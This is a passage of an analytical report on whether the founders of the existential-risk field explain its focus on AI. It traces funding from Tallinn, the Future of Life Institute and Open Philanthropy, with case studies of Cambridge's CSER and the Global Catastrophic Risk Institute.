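# Shared funding as a confounder in testing whether founders explain the priority given to AI risk

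## The founder-effect hypothesis and the three funders

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The threats usually cited are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. A small research field has developed around these threats since the early 2000s, and many of its institutes and donors put AI first. Some critics think this ranking is due more to who started the field than to the evidence. The obvious test is to see how high AI ranks at research centres with other origins. This is difficult because many of those centres have taken money from three donors who also funded much of the rest of the field: Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

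### Where the field came from

The rationalist community formed in the 2000s around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and especially around LessWrong, a shared site whose members try to reason better and like to put numbers on their beliefs. Yudkowsky had already founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up AI. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the donors and organisations around AI risk, that MIRI turned to AI's dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a machine far cleverer than people might wipe out humanity.

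The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 (Campos and Schiff give 2003) to study existential risks of every kind, and the university closed it in 2024. Bostrom had talked with people at MIRI on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book drew largely on ideas from the two institutes and made AI risk much better known.

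Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where a donation or a career does the most good. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, named it in 2011. Its history is usually said to start with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty, but Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, objects that this account omits the movement's roots in AI circles. According to Crary, some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to use rationalist ideas to do good, and Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007. Part of the movement later took up longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should matter most in deciding what to do now. Longtermists therefore place enormous value on preventing extinction.

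### The hypothesis at its strongest

In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few settlers start a new population whose gene frequencies differ from those of the population they left. In a research field, the founder effect is the lasting influence of the first people and ideas on the field's priorities, beyond what evidence alone would produce. The hypothesis for existential risk is that if epidemiologists or arms-control experts had founded the field, its institutes would look at the same evidence today and rank AI lower.

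There is a good case for the founder-effect hypothesis. Campos and Schiff describe a community that was working on AI risk before most universities or other institutions took an interest. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential articles, and researchers still use their vocabulary, including "alignment" (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend). Early donors had no degree courses or track records to go by, so they had to use their own judgement about whom to back.

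The lack of feedback is probably the best support for the hypothesis. Extinction happens once or not at all, so nobody can learn from past cases. As Campos and Schiff explain, grantmakers rely instead on indirect signs of success, and their choice of signs often depends on what they already believe about which developments are dangerous. A bad first guess could therefore last for decades, whereas in most sciences a contrary result would sooner or later count against it.

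The other half of the case concerns funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made it at the turn of 2023–24 in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Using the funders' own websites and two public databases of grants, Weiss-Blatt calculated that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The total left out work on nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Weiss-Blatt then looked at who had funded the organisations behind the two open letters that made AI risk front-page news in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which issued a one-sentence warning about extinction, got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt named the entrepreneur Elon Musk as the main backer of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training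 the largest systems. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported a later Weiss-Blatt total of more than $1 billion, along with the conclusion that the whole ecosystem is "a top down one".

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), Weiss-Blatt also argues that AI was effective altruists' core concern all along and poverty the public face. The article cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman that separates a "public-facing" movement from a "core" one. Weiss-Blatt therefore rejects the idea that effective altruists drifted from poverty to AI, although many people saw a change of course in 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared AI the world's most pressing problem. If Weiss-Blatt is right, the priority was there at the founding and the money came afterwards, as the hypothesis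 requires.

The tally rests on public records, and there is little reason to doubt its rough size. But it only measures spending, and donors could have spent that much either to make AI risk a priority or because they agreed that it was one. Weiss-Blatt also did not compare the half billion with what the same donors spent on pandemics or nuclear weapons, which would be necessary to support a claim about AI's rank among existential risks.

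In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. They argue that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, and that the movement's ideas, staff and money have spread into politics. Their main example is a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

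Their deeper complaint is about expected value, the practice of multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might otherwise live, outweighs any concern about the present. This explains why someone might put extinction above discrimination or surveillance, but not why AI should come above an engineered virus, since the same calculation applies to both. Loi and colleagues come closer to an explanation when they suspect that the method leads people to favour dangers with a short causal path that is easy to model, and to neglect slow ones, such as a decline in human rights that weakens democracies until they cannot cooperate in a crisis. They concede that this needs empirical research. But a virus also has a short causal path, so this doesn't explain why AI should come first either.

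The founders' history does single out AI, because Yudkowsky and MIRI's early staff wanted to build it before they turned to existential risk. Loi and colleagues do not go so far as to say that this explains the ranking. The full hypothesis combines this history with their point about method and Weiss-Blatt's point about money.

### The rival explanation

Researchers and donors may also agree because they looked at the same facts. On this rival account, each group judged AI to be the gravest or the most neglected danger, and the donors gave money because of that judgement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because some wealthy people think it is serious. He added that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, they have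 had little success.

Supporters of this account can point to converts from outside. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, left Google and said his main reason was growing worry about AI's risks. Yoshua Bengio, his co-winner, signed the letter calling for a pause. Neither owed his career to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Hundreds of professors also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. But this evidence is weaker than it appears. Weiss-Blatt notes that many who signed the pause letter did not believe AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other harms. The one-sentence statement placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so a person could sign it while ranking AI below both.

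Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest of the three funders, is another convert. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls spending years on global health and US policy, and initially doubting that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. Berger kept half-expecting AI progress to slow down, but it didn't, and continued fast progress now looks to Berger like the default. A change of mind on the merits ought to look like this, because it responds to a measured trend. But Berger had worked for a decade in an organisation that was already paying for research on AI risk, so this can't count as an outsider's verdict.

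The two explanations are compatible, because founders might have drawn attention to a danger that others then judged serious for themselves. Neither settles whether AI deserves its rank, since people can arrive at a true belief through an accident of history. But they lead to different predictions about people with no tie to the founders. If AI ranks high because people judged the danger serious for themselves, those without such ties should rank it about as high once they have studied it.

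### Three sources of money

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), he founded and funded both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Cambridge centre dates from 2012, so his giving in this field goes back at least that far.

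From 2020 to 2024, Tallinn tied a yearly pledge to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The pledge for 2024 came to $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that actual giving was higher, with $51 million in grants plus $2 million for administration and software. Tallinn gave at least another $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main channel for this giving. Twelve advisers, in three groups, took part in the 2025 round. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the advisers and Tallinn entered numerical estimates of how much good further money would do at each applicant, and that these estimates determined the recommended sums. The fund gave an estimated $35 million in 2025 and plans to give between $20 million and $40 million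 in 2026. Most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI.

The Future of Life Institute is a recipient as well as a donor. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded it in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, which paid for what the institute describes as the first academic grant programme in AI safety. The institute's *Finances* page names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as its "largest donor by far" because of a single unconditional gift in 2021, so Weiss-Blatt's statement that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds cannot be true of its whole history. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values Buterin's gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. The institute converted it into around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a report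 on a crypto exchange's news feed. The same report says that Buterin had expected the institute to sell no more than $25 million worth, and that he no longer feels closely aligned with the institute, which has moved from many existential risks towards campaigning on AI.

The Future of Life Institute made grants of $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. In 2025 its grants rose to $26.7 million, out of $46.2 million in total spending. These figures are audited but are not broken down by type of risk.

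The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related body whose board includes the institute's executive director. The *Finances* page adds that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, that the institute did only limited fundraising in 2025, and that funds functioning as an endowment covered the gap between its income and its spending. This suggests that the foundation holds what is left of Buterin's gift, though neither document says so. Identifying only the foundation that transferred the money would miss the original donor.

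Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of the three. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* dates the launch to 2014 and names Good Ventures as the main funder. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and made AI a priority area the next year. By 2023 it had given the field about $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff. They find the importance of this money "difficult to overstate" because it paid to train young researchers, kept MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute going, and helped start many new organisations.

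Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, which include malaria, farm animals and housing. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. It reports that its grants for technical AI safety, which exclude policy work and training, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A broader estimate puts its 2025 spending on AI risk at about $400 million, which would be more than its total up to 2023. That estimate includes some money from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks, and it leaves out unpublished grants, which would raise the total by an unknown amount. Guesses for 2026 go as high as $1 billion, but Berger warned in March 2026 that giving on AI might not rise dramatically that year.

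### Comparing centres by origin

A simple test of the founder-effect hypothesis is to sort research centres by lineage, meaning descent from the effective-altruist or rationalist communities through founders, staff, board or ideas, and compare how high they rank AI among existential risks. If centres without the lineage rank it just as high, founders look like a poor explanation. If only centres with the lineage put AI first, the hypothesis gains support.

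Linked money is funding whose original donor belongs to those communities or gives on their advice. It can distort the comparison in several ways, and correcting one distortion can make another worse. Whether Buterin's gift qualifies as linked money is debatable. Weiss-Blatt counts Buterin among the movement's donors.

Funding may be a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause, a centre's lineage, and the outcome, the rank the centre gives AI. Suppose a donor who already worries about AI sets up a new centre, recruits its director from the rationalist community, and separately pays for a team to work on AI. Lineage and priority would then go together even if the director's background made no difference, because the donor produced both. In that case, it would be right to compare only centres with similar funding.

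In other cases money is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose two effective altruists found a centre with no fixed agenda. They know people at a foundation, the foundation offers a grant for AI research, and a few years later most of the staff work on AI. Here the founders shaped the priority through the grant, so comparing only centres with similar funding would understate the founder effect by removing the part that runs through money. A table of grants can look the same whether funding is a confounder or a mediator. To tell which it is, a researcher needs to know who had the idea first, who approached whom, and when the AI work began.

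Selection by funders occurs when funders choose institutions that already hold the priorities in question. For example, a group of engineers with no tie to either community might decide by itself that AI is the greatest danger, and a foundation might then read its papers and fund it. Anyone who later looks at the accounts will find linked money alongside a high ranking for AI and may conclude that the money caused the ranking, when the group would have written the same papers anyway. Some selection of this kind is ordinary practice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving issued a call for proposals listing research directions in AI safety, and a call like that mostly attracts people who already want to do such work. General support, which the recipient may spend as it chooses, gives a funder less influence over the agenda than a grant for a named project, though a centre that hopes for a renewal may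 still consider the funder's preferences.

Another problem is a contaminated comparison group, in which some supposedly independent institutions have received the influence under test. A drug trial has this problem when patients in the placebo group get hold of the drug. Suppose a survey finds that centres founded by climate scientists and physicists rank AI as high as the effective altruists do, and its author reports that origin makes no difference. But several of those centres had depended on grants from Open Philanthropy. The agreement would then fit the rival explanation, but it would fit equally well if the founders' influence had reached both groups through money. Regranting, in which one funder passes on another's money as grants of its own, makes such cases easy to miss.

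Dropping every centre that has taken linked money and comparing the rest would exaggerate the founder effect if funders seek out centres that already take AI seriously. Dropping the funded centres would then remove the outsiders who reached that judgement by themselves, and the centres left over would tend to be those that never cared much about AI. The comparison would work if funders gave at random.

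## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is difficult to place in a comparison by origin, because there is a good case both for and against calling it independent of effective altruism and the rationalists. Two of its three founders were eminent academics whose careers owed nothing to either community. The third, Jaan Tallinn, provided the money that started it. Among its grants with published amounts, most of the money came from a foundation outside both communities, but its first manager came from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

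### The founders and the first manager

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then Astronomer Royal, had warned since the start of the century that the planet's future now depended on one species, humans. CSER's *About us* page begins the centre's history with that warning. In 2012 Rees, Tallinn and Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair in philosophy, set out to use a small part of the university's talent and reputation to help humanity survive.

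Tallinn had come to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to a 2018 Popular Science profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across an essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would end human civilisation within thirty years. He spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's other work, then wrote to him, and the two talked for four hours in a Californian café. Tallinn gave $5,000 to the institute that became MIRI. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000.

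The founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Price then contacted the Future of Humanity Institute about applying for academic grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council, a public body that funds university research across Europe, to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Bostrom was a co-investigator along with Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid ranked highly and got through the first two rounds, but CSER later announced that it had failed in the last.

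If the bid had succeeded, a public body with no tie to either community would have paid for CSER's first research, and Bostrom would have helped lead it. Anyone who checked only the source of the money would have classed the programme as independent.

All three founders had other full-time jobs, so they needed somebody to run the centre. Tallinn's seed gift paid the Future of Humanity Institute for part of the time of one of its managers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the institute used the money to hire part-time cover. Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's acting manager in 2013, under the founders' guidance. The gift also paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and writing grant applications. Cambridge's humanities research centre hosted CSER and gave it administrative help. Several well-known scientists and philosophers, including Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers, joined its advisory board.

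*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that Tallinn's seed gift was £60,000, or about $100,000 at the rate Beckstead used, and that some of it was still unspent. Nick Beckstead worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he warned readers that he might have asked easy questions. Popular Science puts Tallinn's initial outlay at close to $200,000. Beckstead's figure is probably the better one for the first gift, because it came from the manager soon after the event. The magazine may have included later gifts.

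Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that he was increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80% and would spend the other 20% at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also listed CSER among that institute's achievements, as one of two centres that its members and associates had "advised and supported". He had a reason to present the institute's record favourably, because the conversation was about what it could do with more money, but the way he split his own time between the two supports his claim.

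CSER's next two donors were Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, the effective-altruist careers organisation. CSER said he had also helped to establish The Life You Can Save, a charity inspired by Peter Singer's work on poverty. His gift is linked money on any definition. Elenowitz was managing director of a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Nothing in CSER's account of her suggests a tie to either community.

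The announcement gives no amounts. Beckstead mentions a pledge of £50,000 a year for three years and £24,000 that paid for Ó hÉigeartaigh's extra days. He doesn't name the donors, but some of this money may have come from Wage and Elenowitz. Even with the whole pledge, CSER would have raised less than £250,000. That was enough for a manager and some workshops, but a single postdoc would have taken the pledge plus another £20,000 a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator would cost between £1.5 million and £2 million over three years. He thought the centre needed close to that to get started.

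### The money for research

CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, between two grants from very different sources. In July the Future of Life Institute had awarded £1 million to CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute together. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names Musk and Open Philanthropy as the original donors. The grant was for AI alone. CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact* quotes a plan to study the long-term effects of AI, its strategic implications and the policies that might reduce its risks. Both announcements give a single sum for the two institutes, so CSER's share is uncertain. Still, within three years of its founding CSER had received money from all three of the field's main donors, directly from Tallinn and through the Future of Life Institute from Musk and Open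 Philanthropy.

The other grant began in October. It came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of three foundations created by the investor John Templeton, and was worth $2,744,668 over three years, to September 2018. Price directed the project. The summary in the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives AI and biotechnology as examples of technologies that may soon threaten catastrophe. It also describes a danger specific to AI, that it might take power out of human hands altogether. So a foundation outside both communities paid for a project in which AI featured prominently. But applicants usually supply such summaries, so this one is better evidence of what Price and his colleagues proposed than of what the foundation believed.

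The foundation gave a further $1,606,435 for December 2019 to November 2022, this time for a project under Rees. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes an attempt to study global risks as a class, giving pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples. In a February 2020 progress report, CSER listed the three people it had recruited for the project: one to work on communication, one to work on public policy, and a part-time research assistant for Rees. The two Templeton grants total about $4.35 million.

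Tallinn's later gifts were small by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel, recommended three grants to CSER and two to its collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university research groups.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | CSER | $40,000 | The fund's own donor-advised account |
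| 2019, fourth quarter | CSER | $50,000 | The fund's own donor-advised account |
| 2020, first half | Collaboration with the Berkeley charity | $20,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2021, first half | CSER | $145,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2021, first half | Collaboration with the Berkeley charity | $37,000 | Jaan Tallinn |

All five grants were for general support and total $292,000. The fund's list of grants runs to 2026 and includes none to CSER after 2021.

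These grants may have been more valuable than their size suggests. By the second half of 2019, CSER had been without Templeton money for about a year. An institute that depends on project grants is vulnerable in such gaps, when even a little money without conditions can matter a lot. Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the problem to Beckstead in 2014, when the Future of Humanity Institute had run down its reserves to keep two researchers between grants. He called money without conditions "of extremely high value".

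The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more money for other AI work at Cambridge than for CSER itself. In the first half of 2021 it recommended $1 million of Tallinn's money for the research group of David Krueger, who works on AI safety. In 2024 it recommended $280,000 for the university's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Neither grant names CSER as the recipient, so they do not belong in its total, which they would raise from $292,000 to nearly $1.6 million. The size of the 2021 grant still suggests something about Tallinn's priorities, because in that round he gave Krueger's group almost seven times as much as he gave CSER, which studies existential risks of every kind.

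The Future of Life Institute's largest grant to CSER alone came in 2023. It was for $1 million and is easy to confuse with the joint grant of 2015, which was for £1 million. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists the amount and says the grant had paid for a five-year post for CSER's next director. According to the institute, CSER could not have recruited a director of that calibre without it. The original donor was probably Vitalik Buterin, so it is debatable whether this was linked money.

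The new director was Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University. An outside funder paid for his post and might have wanted one of its own people in it, but Connelly had taken up the subject before CSER existed, and by a different route. From 2009 to 2013 he ran a research programme on threats to the planet, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change (CSER, 2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $27,000 in 2024 for History Lab, the project on state secrecy that Connelly had led at Columbia, but that grant came after his appointment and cannot explain an interest in catastrophes that he already had fifteen years earlier.

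Connelly's five-year term would have run until 2028, but by May 2026 the Centre had a new director, S.M. Amadae. She is a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The institute's grant may still be paying for the post.

A more recent donor, the software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg, came to CSER through his friend Rees. He has endowed a permanent chair there, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls the gift "multi-million-dollar" but gives no figure. Feinberg's worries include pandemics, nuclear confrontation, climate change and AI getting out of control, but his first example is a flood or solar flare that knocks out a region's electricity. A university normally invests an endowment and spends the return,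 so the professor's job won't depend on pleasing a donor every few years.

CSER also has a teaching role. It is part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. The University of Cambridge's job notice *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* describes a post, starting by September 2026, that combines research at CSER with helping to teach a master's course. The course gives the university a reason to keep staff at CSER that doesn't depend on donors.

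CSER has income beyond these grants. In its February 2020 report, CSER said it had been recruiting for up to four research posts, compared with the three that Templeton money had just filled. The grant for these posts, from an unnamed donor, ran until August 2024, nearly two years after the second Templeton project ended. Another grant, also from an unnamed donor, paid for a researcher on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. CSER's *Support us* page thanks a list of benefactors "amongst others", so that list is incomplete too. Templeton supplied most of the money in grants with published amounts, but it may not have supplied most of CSER's budget.

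### Whether to call it independent

One argument for calling CSER independent is that Cambridge houses the centre and appoints its academic staff. A donor can refuse to renew a grant, but cannot hire or dismiss a professor. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* page lists him as a member of the advisory board, where he can give advice but does not control what anyone studies. Price and Rees, who directed the Templeton projects, were well known for work in other subjects long before they met Tallinn, so neither had much to lose by disagreeing with him about AI.

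The later funding also supports this view. The Templeton projects could have gone ahead without the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to CSER, and Feinberg came because of Rees. The main exception is the director's post, which CSER filled with a historian from outside the field's founding circle.

AI research at Cambridge also attracted money from outsiders. In 2016 CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate centre for research on AI, with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. The trust had asked for bold ideas and chose this one. The grant was more than twice the Templeton total, and none of it was linked money.

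But the proposal came from people already at CSER. The Future of Life Institute reported that Cambridge had developed it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager from Bostrom's institute who was by then CSER's executive director, and that Price was to direct the new centre. The £10 million came from an independent donor, so classifying the research by its funding would miss Ó hÉigeartaigh's part in proposing the centre.

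The Future of Humanity Institute is an even clearer example of how funding can mislead as a test of independence. In 2014 it had a budget of about £700,000, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that more than 80% of it came from industry and academic funders. Judged by its funding, the institute would have looked more independent than CSER did at the time, yet it was Bostrom's own institute and the field partly began there. Templeton's support is therefore not enough to establish that CSER was independent.

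The case against independence therefore depends mostly on people and the order of events. Tallinn's £60,000 is tiny compared with what CSER has received since, but it came first and paid the person who wrote the grant applications. In the spring of 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh was preparing a request for £1.5 million to a large foundation. Beckstead doesn't name the foundation, but Templeton would fit the size and timing. If it was Templeton, Tallinn's gift helped bring in the money that now makes CSER look independent of him, and so would be a mediator.

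In 2018 CSER had about twenty researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people would come because of a widely accepted threat such as climate change and stay because of the prospect of superintelligent machines. On this view CSER's breadth is no sign of independence, because at least one founder valued it as a way to draw people to AI risk. Rees and Price may not have shared that aim, and Tallinn's hope is not evidence that any researcher switched to AI.

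For testing the founder-effect hypothesis, the case against treating CSER as independent is stronger than the case for it. CSER would contaminate a comparison group because Yudkowsky had persuaded one of its founders, Tallinn, and it had a manager on loan from Bostrom. University governance may have limited their influence later, but it could not change how the centre began. Adjusting for funding would not solve the problem, because Tallinn was both a founder and the first donor.

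CSER is also a poor example of a centre created by the two communities alone, given what Rees and Price contributed. If its researchers rank AI first, that could be due to Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh or to the researchers' own judgement, and it is impossible to determine which from the centre's funding history. A low ranking would be more informative, because it would mean that a centre could have Tallinn as a founder, his money at the start and a manager from Bostrom's institute, and still not adopt their priority.

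## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies all kinds of threats to civilisation, from nuclear war and pandemics to asteroids and AI. GCRI had neither Tallinn's money nor a manager from Bostrom's institute at its start, whereas CSER had both. It had worked on other risks for about four years before it took a grant from any of the field's three main donors. Its publications from before and after that grant can be compared to check whether its subjects changed when its funding did.

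### Founders from risk analysis

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011. According to GCRI, they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional society for people who study risks. Baum came from engineering and climate economics. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, then a doctorate in geography on discounting, the practice of giving distant costs and benefits less weight than near ones. Barrett had a doctorate in engineering and public policy and became GCRI's research director.

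Judging by Baum's *Publications*, most of their early work had nothing to do with AI. In 2013 they modelled how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Baum and other colleagues studied what would happen if a war or pandemic interrupted an attempt to cool the climate artificially, and how survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild. By 2015 Baum was writing mainly about nuclear winter, refuges and ways to feed people if farming failed worldwide.

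AI was an early side interest. In 2011 Baum published a survey, with Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel, of when experts expected AI to match people. Ben Goertzel was a leading advocate of building such systems. In 2013 Baum wrote for Scientific American's blogs about *Our Final Invention*, a book on AI's dangers, and asked in his headline whether AI was "the defining issue for humanity". Nobody had yet given GCRI a grant for AI alone.

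Effective altruism got its name in the year GCRI opened, so GCRI's founders can hardly have come from the movement. Baum knew the older literature. In 2009 he reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection co-edited by Bostrom, and from 2012 to 2016 he was an affiliate scholar at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. But he didn't simply adopt Bostrom's case. In 2015 he argued that people can do a lot to prevent catastrophes without the longtermist appeal to the interests of those who might live millions of years from now.

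Closer ties came later. Baum became a research affiliate of CSER in 2017 and joined its advisory board in 2023. By 2021 he was giving talks to effective-altruist groups in New York and Washington, and Barrett had a second job at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that also worked with CSER. Jared Brown, GCRI's adviser on government affairs in 2019, was at the Future of Life Institute by 2021 and helped Barrett contribute to the US government's guidelines on AI risk. These ties all formed after GCRI first took money from the field's main donors in 2015, so they cannot explain why GCRI began, and they may partly result from that funding.

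### From homeland security to superintelligence

GCRI's first grants were $8,400 from a donor called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $8,658 from the Skoll Global Threats Fund for a survey about climate research. Its main funder until 2016 was the US Department of Homeland Security, which gave $185,000 in four grants, three to study catastrophic risks from new technologies and one to study weaknesses in computer authentication. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, gave $58,000, part of it to estimate the probability and effects of nuclear war.

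In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded GCRI $100,000 through the same grant programme that paid for CSER's joint project with Oxford. In *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, Baum named Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as the source of the money. The founders and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed to set out the steps by which people might build superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) and estimate how likely each step was.

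The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence* lists fault trees and influence diagrams as Baum and Barrett's tools. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers have long used fault trees for nuclear reactors. An influence diagram adds the decisions that could change the odds, such as a law requiring safety measures. Baum and Barrett were applying their own field's methods to a subject the donors cared about.

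The same page lists Baum's organisation as Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, the charity that receives money on GCRI's behalf, so anyone who searched the page for GCRI's name would miss the grant.

Baum's list of grants, which covers only major items, totals about $360,000 for GCRI up to 2016. The Future of Life Institute supplied 28% of that, and about 70% came from the US government, Skoll and the Swedish charity, so GCRI was financially an outsider at that point.

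### Gordon Irlam

That changed because of one private donor, Gordon Irlam, who gave GCRI $975,000 in six gifts between 2017 and 2022, all for AI. He began with $15,000 for a study of AI and geopolitics and $60,000 for interviews about projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then gave $250,000 for work in each of 2019 and 2020, and $200,000 for each of the next two years.

The first large gift went mainly to salaries. GCRI announced that the money would fund Baum and Robert de Neufville, the communications director, during 2019, and listed six AI projects it would support. GCRI had in effect committed much of the working time of two of its three senior people to AI.

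Irlam is hard to classify. In *My journey from advocate to philanthropist*, Irlam (2018) recalls starting as a volunteer for RESULTS, a group that lobbies Congress for action on poverty and disease, and doesn't mention effective altruism. *The Gordon R Irlam Charitable Foundation*, a Cause IQ profile compiled from tax filings, dates his family foundation to 2001, ten years before effective altruism had a name, and gives RESULTS as its leading example of a recipient.

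But Irlam thinks about giving much as effective altruists do. He runs a website, the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, that tracks how effective each organisation is. NCFP's *Gordon Irlam*, a profile from a centre for family philanthropy, gives his foundation's two interests as global health and long-term AI risk, an unusual pairing outside effective altruism. When he renewed his support for 2020, he told GCRI that it mattered enormously whether people heeded the advice of "technical AGI safety", a term the field's founders use.

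There is no good evidence that Irlam belonged to the effective-altruist or rationalist communities or gave on their advice, so it is doubtful that his gifts were linked money. He may have become concerned about AI by reading the founders' writings, in which case the founders influenced GCRI through him even if he joined neither community.

GCRI's known grants from 2011 to 2024 total about $1.9 million. The Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley charity (which gave $25,000 in 2018) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 36% of that. If Irlam's gifts also count as linked money, the linked share rises to 86%.

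### General support through Tallinn's fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended eight grants to GCRI between 2019 and 2024, all for general support.

| Round | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $60,000 | The fund's own donor-advised account |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $30,000 | The fund's own donor-advised account |
| 2020, first half | $90,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
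| 2020, first half | $50,000 | Jed McCaleb |
| 2020, second half | $209,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2021, first half | $48,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022, first half | $15,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2024 | $53,000 | Jaan Tallinn |

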